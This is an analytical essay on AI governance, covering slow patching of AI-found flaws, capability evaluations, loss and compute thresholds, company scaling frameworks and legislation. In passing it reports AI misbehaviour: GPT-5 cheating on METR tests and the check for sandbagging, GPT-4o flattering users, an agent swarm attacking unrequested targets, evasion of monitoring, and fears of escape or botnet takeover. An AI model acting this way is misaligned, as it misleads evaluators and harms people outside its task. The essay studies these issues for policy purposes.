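An adaptation buffer is useful only if defenders can finish their work before it ends. After a software flaw is found, someone has to report it, a maintainer has to write a fix and users have to install it. AI has sped up discovery much more than these later steps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws. Seven months after Anthropic announced Glasswing, the list had 217 flaws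 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, so only about 4% had been fixed according to the list. The backlog is large, although some of the reports may have been recent and VulnCheck was critical of the project.

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because they can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a free fix for a flaw in Windows, but too few organisations installed it. Two months later the WannaCry worm used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Attackers now need less time. The group that exploited the BeyondTrust flaw did so within four days of its disclosure.

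Replacing encryption takes longer still, because both ends of a connection have to support the new method and old methods are built into equipment that people rarely update. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had discovered, during tests of unreleased models, weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The problem lies in the mathematics behind those methods, so it existed long before anyone noticed it. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They did not name any algorithm and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

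American agencies described the threat in different terms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat in a notice on 2 December. On the same day, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both statements can be true if only a well-equipped adversary could carry out an attack, or if an attack would first require more work, but the public cannot check. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

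The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. The US standards agency NIST published the first of these in August 2024 to protect against future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching to them several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Even two rich technology companies that are rushing to switch will therefore have taken up to almost three years from the publication of the standards. In 2022 the US government set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035.

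Some systems have no operator who can make the switch for everyone. Bitcoin's users, for example, use signatures based on elliptic curves to prove that they own their coins. The Rupture Brief notes that the joint statement does not say whether the weaknesses affect elliptic-curve mathematics. If they did, Bitcoin's developers would have to agree on a replacement and owners would have to move their coins to it.

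A late switch also cannot protect old secrets. An adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them once an attack becomes practical, so each year before the switch adds to the messages that might later be readable. Keeping the weaknesses secret gives defenders more time, but nobody knows how much. Other laboratories could rediscover them, and those laboratories now know from the announcement that there is something to find.

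The cryptographic findings illustrate a harm that an adoption trigger would miss. Before the public had used the models, the capability results led at least two large companies to change their migration plans and the US government to call for a faster switch. Because the companies had run the tests before release, defence could begin before any known attack.

### Restricting releases or building resilience

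The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about what governments should do with such evidence, though he agrees that AI is changing the labour market slowly. He argues that AI, unlike earlier general-purpose technologies, creates new dangers that even its developers do not foresee. In his view, this can justify "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He does not specify which products or what level of danger.

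In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order. They think governments should need stronger reasons for such measures, but they do not rule them out.

Their main objection is practical. Nuclear non-proliferation has been partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and to hide. They argue that AI has no equivalent because its core techniques are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. Preventing the spread of a capability would require ever stricter controls, first on releases, then on open-weight models and perhaps eventually on the movement of researchers. A single breakthrough that made training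 cheaper could undo them all and leave a society that had relied on them badly prepared.

They also point to past restrictions that went too far. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making information on the internet. Congress passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, then later removed most of those controls. Strong encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

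Kapoor and Narayanan would prefer that governments invest in resilience. They write that society dealt with internet worms by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and distributing fixes more effectively, rather than by restricting computers. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found some kinds of flaws far faster than people can. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to the systems being tested. Equivalent measures in biology include screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking dangerous substances. These measures work whether or not an attacker used AI, and they leave AI companies free to release their products.

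Supporters of restriction can answer that the earlier tools were much less capable, since they had missed the FFmpeg flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the earlier transition was painful, that fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites during it, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. Resilience also requires many organisations to act, and the American government has been slow to fund or coordinate them. Restrictions on a few developers can take effect while that work is still under way.

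This reply is a stronger argument for temporary restrictions than for permanent ones. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well. They claim that restriction gains only a few months, which is a reason to doubt that it can protect society for long, but a few months are enough to repair some of the most widely used software. Browser maintainers can send most users a fix within weeks, while a hospital with old equipment or a government that has to replace the encryption in thousands of systems cannot make repairs that quickly.

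Resilience has a similar weakness for harms that begin inside a developer. Better-defended hospitals would suffer less if a model escaped a test, but defending them would not make the test safe or slow the research that produced the model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that laws requiring companies to describe their safety practices are no longer sufficient, and cites loss of control and automated research among its reasons. Anthropic has commercial interests in how governments regulate its competitors, so its support for stronger rules is not independent evidence that they would work. Even so, somebody has to address these risks at the developer, because the harm would begin there.

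## What capability evaluations can tell a regulator

When adoption figures give no warning, a regulator has to rely mainly on tests of the models themselves. Some tests can show that a model is too weak to be dangerous and others that it may be strong enough, but few do both well. The results also depend on choices that evaluators make before testing begins.

### From a threat to a threshold

An evaluation starts with a threat model, a description of how a capability could lead to harm. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses threat models to choose "tripwires", capabilities that a model should not have unless certain safeguards are in place. One of his six candidates is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He looks for threats that nobody could prevent cheaply and that have a substantial chance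 of causing more than $10 billion in damage or a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion.

A threat model can exaggerate the danger if it leaves out how people would respond. In Karnofsky's example of fraud, banks might improve their detection after a few early incidents, before losses became very large. A threat model can also leave out a route to harm. One limited to customers, for example, would not have covered the break-ins during security tests in 2026.

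Evaluators then need tasks that are safe to run but resemble the dangerous one. In 2024 developers mostly used fairly easy tests, such as questions about chemical and biological weapons. A model that fails such a test is unlikely to be able to guide an amateur through making a weapon, but passing is only weak evidence that it could. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. For weapons, the model might guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making a weapon.

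Evaluators can still use a test that is easier to run if they have good reason to think that any model that passes the hard test would also pass the easier one. If they are wrong, a dangerous model can fail the easier test and look safe. A model that passes the hard test might still be harmless outside the laboratory, but Karnofsky would treat it as dangerous because no practical test would be left to settle the question.

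The score also depends on how well evaluators draw out the model's abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one procedure. Researchers connect the model to tools and to a program, called a scaffold, that runs it step by step. They adjust this setup using a few practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger set. The process typically takes at least one or two weeks.

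Six attempts per task are enough to estimate a model's average performance over many tasks, but they can miss a rare success on one of them. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a particular attack, it will fail all six attempts about 74% of the time. An attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Models can also distort their own scores. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review detected many cases of cheating that would otherwise have raised the score. It also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's confidence in the results still depended partly on checklist answers from OpenAI, the model's developer.

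A score means little without a comparison with people. For misuse, the most useful comparison is often between people who have the model and people who don't. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a trial in which novices attempt the main steps of a simulated biological attack, with or without a model. Small trials of this sort are imprecise. If 3 of 30 novices succeed without the model and 9 of 30 succeed with it, the success rate has tripled, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 40 percentage points. Officials could disagree about whether that result is a serious warning or shows no proven effect.

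METR compares models with experts by time. It pays professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to the model's results, which we can write as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs for the task, and *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon", *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the horizon is four hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a sixteen-hour task.

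The human times can make the horizon too high or too low. METR's professionals have about five years' experience on average, but they don't know the project. Someone who worked on it every day would be faster, so the horizon overstates how much of that person's work the model could do. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that accounting for them would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

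Finally, someone has to choose a trigger level and a safety margin. The margin has to cover measurement error and whatever progress developers make before the next test. Suppose models become dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours, horizons double every four months, and evaluators run tests every six months. The horizon grows 2.8-fold between tests, so the regulator should set the trigger at about 14 hours. Allowing for a 2.3-fold measurement error lowers the trigger to about 6 hours. If the measurements are accurate, the rule will then restrict models almost eleven months before they become dangerous.

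METR looked ahead in a similar way when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extrapolated capability trends so that its risk judgement would also cover the next six months of development, which held only if the trends did not change suddenly.

### Do scores predict useful work?

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is one of the benchmarks closest to paid work. They gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often evaluators judged the result to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, but later models have done far better. A regulator who dismissed the index in 2025 because of the low scores would soon have been out of date.

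Freelance projects are easier to delegate than most jobs, because the client can describe the work in a brief and reject the result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on its general capability index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's benchmark figures were extrapolated from another index, which may explain some of the gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, a regulator who took the benchmark horizons literally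 would expect effects on real work about 20 months too early. The error would be larger if internal horizons continue to grow more slowly than benchmark-based ones, as Naam found at OpenAI.

Inconsistent performance probably explains part of the difference. In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user could therefore infer little about any particular task from an average success rate near 50%.

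Small error rates also compound across steps. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake only 54% of the time. An employer might reasonably refuse to rely on it, but an attacker who can easily retry and needs only one success might not mind. A regulator should therefore look mainly at consistency when anticipating job losses, and at the best result anyone can get from the model when anticipating misuse.

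METR's early-2025 experiment, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, is now mainly of historical interest. The 16 programmers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. They mostly used models such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR began a second experiment in August 2025. Returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI and new ones about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect.

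Those later figures probably understate the benefit. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers kept some tasks out of the study because they expected AI to speed them up. Many also ran AI agents on several tasks at once, so time per task no longer reflected how much they got done. As AI became more useful, it became harder to find people willing to work without it for comparison.

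### When models outgrow the tests

A test also stops being informative once the best models pass almost all of it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest measured by then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

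METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for the model. The upper end is more than twelve times the lower, a gap equal to over fourteen months of progress if time horizons double every four months. Evaluators could not have told whether the model had crossed a 24-hour limit. In May, METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

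Longer tests are expensive because people have to take them too. Having three professionals attempt each of a hundred 40-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. For many of its existing long tasks, METR used estimates of how long a person would take.

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. They again rated tasks by how long human testers took, but added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. It also reports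 that, on the original chart, the length of tasks that leading models could complete had a doubling time of four months.

The models did worse at work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The way developers train models may explain this pattern. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful results, works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. These tasks are also the easiest to test, so a regulator who relies on automatic tests will tend to measure models on the tasks they do best.

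The rate of progress is better established than any single time horizon. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% whichever assumptions were used. But multiplying task length by the same factor does not always represent the same gain in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from thirty minutes to five hours. A regulator who extrapolated from progress on the shorter tasks would have expected AI to reach the next threshold too soon.

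### Should pretraining loss set a speed limit?

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an indicator that does not depend on choosing tasks. Before developers apply reinforcement learning, they pretrain a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how well it predicts text it has not seen:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

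perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. If that probability is one quarter, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so lower values of both are better.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that the many techniques developers use mostly make use of the intelligence that comes from this training. He wanted developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross a limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes in favour of this proposal that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

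Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, with figures from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

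| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss does little to rule that out.

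In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect from 19 open-weight reasoning models. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the leading closed models behave the same way, a cap on loss could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over neatly, especially since a cap would push developers to put more effort into other ways of improving capability.

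Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would respond. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), he argues that developers could change their training methods to make the measured loss worse while keeping the model just as capable, at almost no cost. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could be as capable as you like in other respects.

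Developers might also shift their effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Loss can still reveal a change of pace that would be hard to see in saturated tests. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures and finds that loss (log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.05 below the current loss would have taken more than two years to reach at the old rate, but would take less than four months at the new one.

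The same data illustrate Kaplan's main objection. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A loss limit would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, including reasoning models.

The acceleration might be partly an artefact of measuring loss on code. OpenAI used a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov found that using code or web text made little difference to his own results, which weakens the objection somewhat. Companies are harder to compare, because each measures loss on its own data and divides text into tokens differently. They would have to agree on a common measure before one limit could apply to all of them.

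Kaplan would track three measures alongside loss: the capability of the fully trained model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are much closer to the harms a regulator would want to prevent, but they have the elicitation and saturation problems that make loss attractive by comparison. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check the figures.

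### Training compute as a stand-in

Training compute is a cruder indicator than loss, but a regulator can have it sooner, because a developer can estimate it before training begins but can test the finished model only at the end. A model also cannot reduce its measured training compute by underperforming on tests. Several AI rules therefore use compute thresholds, and 10^26 operations is a common one.

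Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said many of them were far below that figure. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would thus have missed some of the year's most capable models, and a regulator who relied on outside estimates might not have realised it.

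A fixed compute threshold lets through more capable models every year, mainly because algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that took 10^26 operations to train will take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. A regulator could compensate by dividing the threshold by six each year, but the rule would then cover more and more developers, including some that use compute inefficiently and produce weak models.

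Nobody outside the companies can measure the rate of improvement directly. Epoch AI combines its capability index with data on training compute to estimate how much of the progress came from more compute and how much from better software. If outsiders have overestimated training compute by more for recent models than for older ones, they have probably underestimated progress in software.

A company with a very large computing budget can run many experiments and train many models, even if no single run crosses a threshold. Compute may therefore be more useful for deciding which developers must run evaluations than for deciding which models are dangerous.

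### When a model crosses a threshold

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe capability thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for transformative effects in the real world. A model must be able to do legal research before it can replace the people who do it, but replacing them may also require law firms to reorganise and courts to accept the model's work.

Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs benchmarks for AI agents, into an early-warning system that would identify when agents have crossed the thresholds for transformative effects in various fields. They stress that they want to measure the present, not predict the future. The results would also test their theory, because once agents have the necessary capability, any remaining delay in those effects must come from barriers outside the technology. If large effects followed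 quickly, Narayanan and Kapoor would have overestimated those barriers.

Some harms do not require a model to cross any such threshold. Flattering users, as GPT-4o did, does not take professional skill, and a leaderboard of difficult tasks would not have revealed the problem in advance. A public leaderboard also covers only the models its operators can test, so it could not include Anthropic's unreleased models, for instance, unless the company gave outsiders access.

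## Capability triggers in law and company policy

AI companies wrote the first capability triggers and still decide when most of these triggers apply. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful models, but the laws identify those models by training compute and mostly require developers to publish plans, run tests and report incidents. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive and others proposed going much further by limiting how fast AI improves.

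### If-then commitments

Company triggers usually take the form that Karnofsky calls an "if-then commitment". If a model has capability X, which he calls a tripwire, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or development if it needs more time. By December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would write one.

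If-then commitments are meant for safeguards that are expensive or take a long time to prepare, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably or protecting its parameters from thieves who have inside help. A company can adopt a cheap safeguard as soon as a risk looks plausible, without waiting for a tripwire. In principle, a safeguard should reduce expected damage by more than it costs, including the cost of delaying useful applications. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, a safeguard that makes it one percentage point less likely is worth up to $1 billion. Estimating that change in likelihood is the hard part, and Karnofsky accepts that it will always involve judgement.

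His candidate tripwires include weapons advice for amateurs, much faster discovery of software flaws, and the automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research. Claude Mythos Preview arguably crossed the software tripwire in April 2026, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic's models are at least close to the AI research tripwire.

Karnofsky observed that companies had published their thresholds without explaining how they chose them. He did not fault them for this, because thorough research could have taken years while capabilities kept advancing.

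### What the companies promised

The early frameworks defined their capability levels loosely. For biological weapons, Karnofsky quotes Google's level as a model capable of "significantly enabling" a non-expert to develop known threats. OpenAI's level was "meaningfully improved assistance" for someone with basic training, and Anthropic's was access that would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe. Even with trial results, reasonable people could disagree about whether a model had crossed any of these levels.

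The choice of baseline matters too. Anthropic compared its models with the search engines and textbooks of the day. A baseline that is updated as technology improves can hide a large total change. If each of five successive models makes an amateur 20% more likely to succeed than the model before it, amateurs end up about 2.5 times as likely to succeed, though no single increase looks alarming. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework avoids this problem for biological and chemical weapons by comparing each model with the tools available in 2021.

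That revision has two levels. At "High", a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before release. At "Critical", a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 sets "critical capability levels", and its tests have an alert threshold that a model should reach before it reaches a critical level, which leaves the company some time to prepare.

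In all three companies, executives or internal committees make the final decision about whether their own product has reached a level at which the company would have to spend more or wait.

Companies can also change the levels, and some changes came just as models were approaching them. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the security standard it was about to apply. OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025 to drop persuasion from the risks it tracks and to let the company adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. By contrast, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

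The largest change came in February 2026, when the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell short. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. That may well be true, but it means the promise lasted only until keeping it might put the company at a disadvantage. Companies do need to revise their trigger levels, since the first ones were educated guesses, but outsiders can't rely much on a trigger that the company can rewrite whenever it likes.

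### Above one threshold and below the next

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones, which could do far more damage. In the system card that reports its safety test results for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that the models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Under a strict if-then rule, only the first conclusion would trigger safeguards, and only those for known weapons. Anthropic introduced protective measures in response to both conclusions, which was more cautious than its trigger required. It had also gone further than required in May 2025, when it applied its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections to Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model needed them.

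The trigger was weak because evaluators cannot ethically test it directly by having people design, make and release a novel weapon to see whether a model helps. They have to use substitutes such as knowledge questions, planning exercises and trials of single steps, each of which covers only part of the process.

This makes "not crossed" the easier conclusion to defend. Evaluators need evidence about every essential step to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but one doubtful step is enough to conclude that it has not. If there are five such steps and evaluators are 90% sure, independently for each, that the model could help enough, they can be only 59% sure that it could do so for all five. They would have to be 99% sure about each step to be 95% sure about all five.

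An intermediate level would use the same evidence better. With 90% confidence about each step, evaluators can be 99% sure that the model helps enough with at least three of the five. A company could promise to add safeguards at that point. It could also tie levels to results it can measure, such as how long novices in a trial take to finish a step or how often an expert has to correct the model.

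More levels would produce more false alarms, and the company would still choose the steps and the cut-offs. Publishing a level before testing would at least stop the company from deciding what counted as serious after seeing the results. As things stood, Anthropic's policy allowed it to do less about novel weapons than it did, and a company under more commercial pressure might have done less.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

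The laws avoid these arguments by using a number that a developer can calculate. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations, and training one with a trillion parameters on the same data takes about 10^26.

| Law | Level | Main duties | Power to stop a release | Status |
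|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Yes, at the Commission's discretion | Duties for new models since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | No | In force since January 2026 |
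| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same levels as California | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model above the compute threshold is "presumed to have high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

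Most of the resulting duties leave the developer free to release the model. But the Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Crossing 10^25 operations allows the Commission to use these powers but does not require it to, and the Act sets no test result that would.

California's SB 53 imposes lighter duties than the EU does, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The EU maximum for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion. But SB 53 does give company triggers some legal force. Large developers must publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and they must comply with it. They can still lower their standards, but if the change is material, they must publish the new version and a justification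 within 30 days.

A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, SB 53, and they removed the ban. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, contained a comparable ban. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he doubted that regulation should be based on the cost and compute of training. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses compute to identify the models it covers but does not restrict their release.

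Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto, defends compute as a first filter. A regulator would test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities and restrict only those that fail. Without the filter, it would have to test thousands of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and start-ups would struggle to pay for the tests. Transformer also points out that a regulator can measure some alternatives, such as a model's number of users, only after deployment. California and New York have adopted compute thresholds, but not the restrictions that were meant to follow from testing.

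Compute thresholds have become a weaker filter. On a plain reading, SB 53 did not require reports on most of Anthropic's 2026 models because they were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, though Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. The EU's lower threshold should cover more of them, but only for a while, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability.

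AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists a White House proposal that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator. Congress had not enacted the proposal by July 2026.

### An accord without a trigger

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

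Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's promise to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies also have to fix any issues they find. But the accord contains no capability trigger, because it sets no level at which a capability becomes an issue and does not require a company to delay or withhold a model.

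The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes a vague reference to future laws or regulations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei had been asking for more than this since at least June, when he called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he went further and argued that developers should slow down.

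Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that, in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet.

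He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. Current models give researchers plenty to study, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with China.

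In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into five principles for legislation. The table follows Stanton's account in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

| Principle | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A company starts training a new frontier model or deploys one internally | The company assesses the risks and discloses serious incidents |
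| Testing and auditing | A new frontier model | Government agencies or licensed bodies test it, and the government can block its release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | A company develops frontier models | Outside evaluators get roughly the access of an employee |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" | Possibly a waiting period before the company can use it to improve future models |
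| Pacing the frontier | Not specified | Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry |

The testing principle would add a power that the American state laws lack. Because it covers training and internal use, it could also apply to accidents and misuse inside a developer, which a rule about releases would miss. But someone would have to interpret "unacceptable risk", and Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The principle would become a governance trigger only once a law or regulator specified which test results count as unacceptable.

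None of the five principles has become federal law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further, and that companies that comply should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

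### A speed limit on self-improvement

The speed limit is meant to keep recursive self-improvement from becoming fully autonomous. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that AI has not yet reached that point. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a version of the limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve the capabilities of future models.

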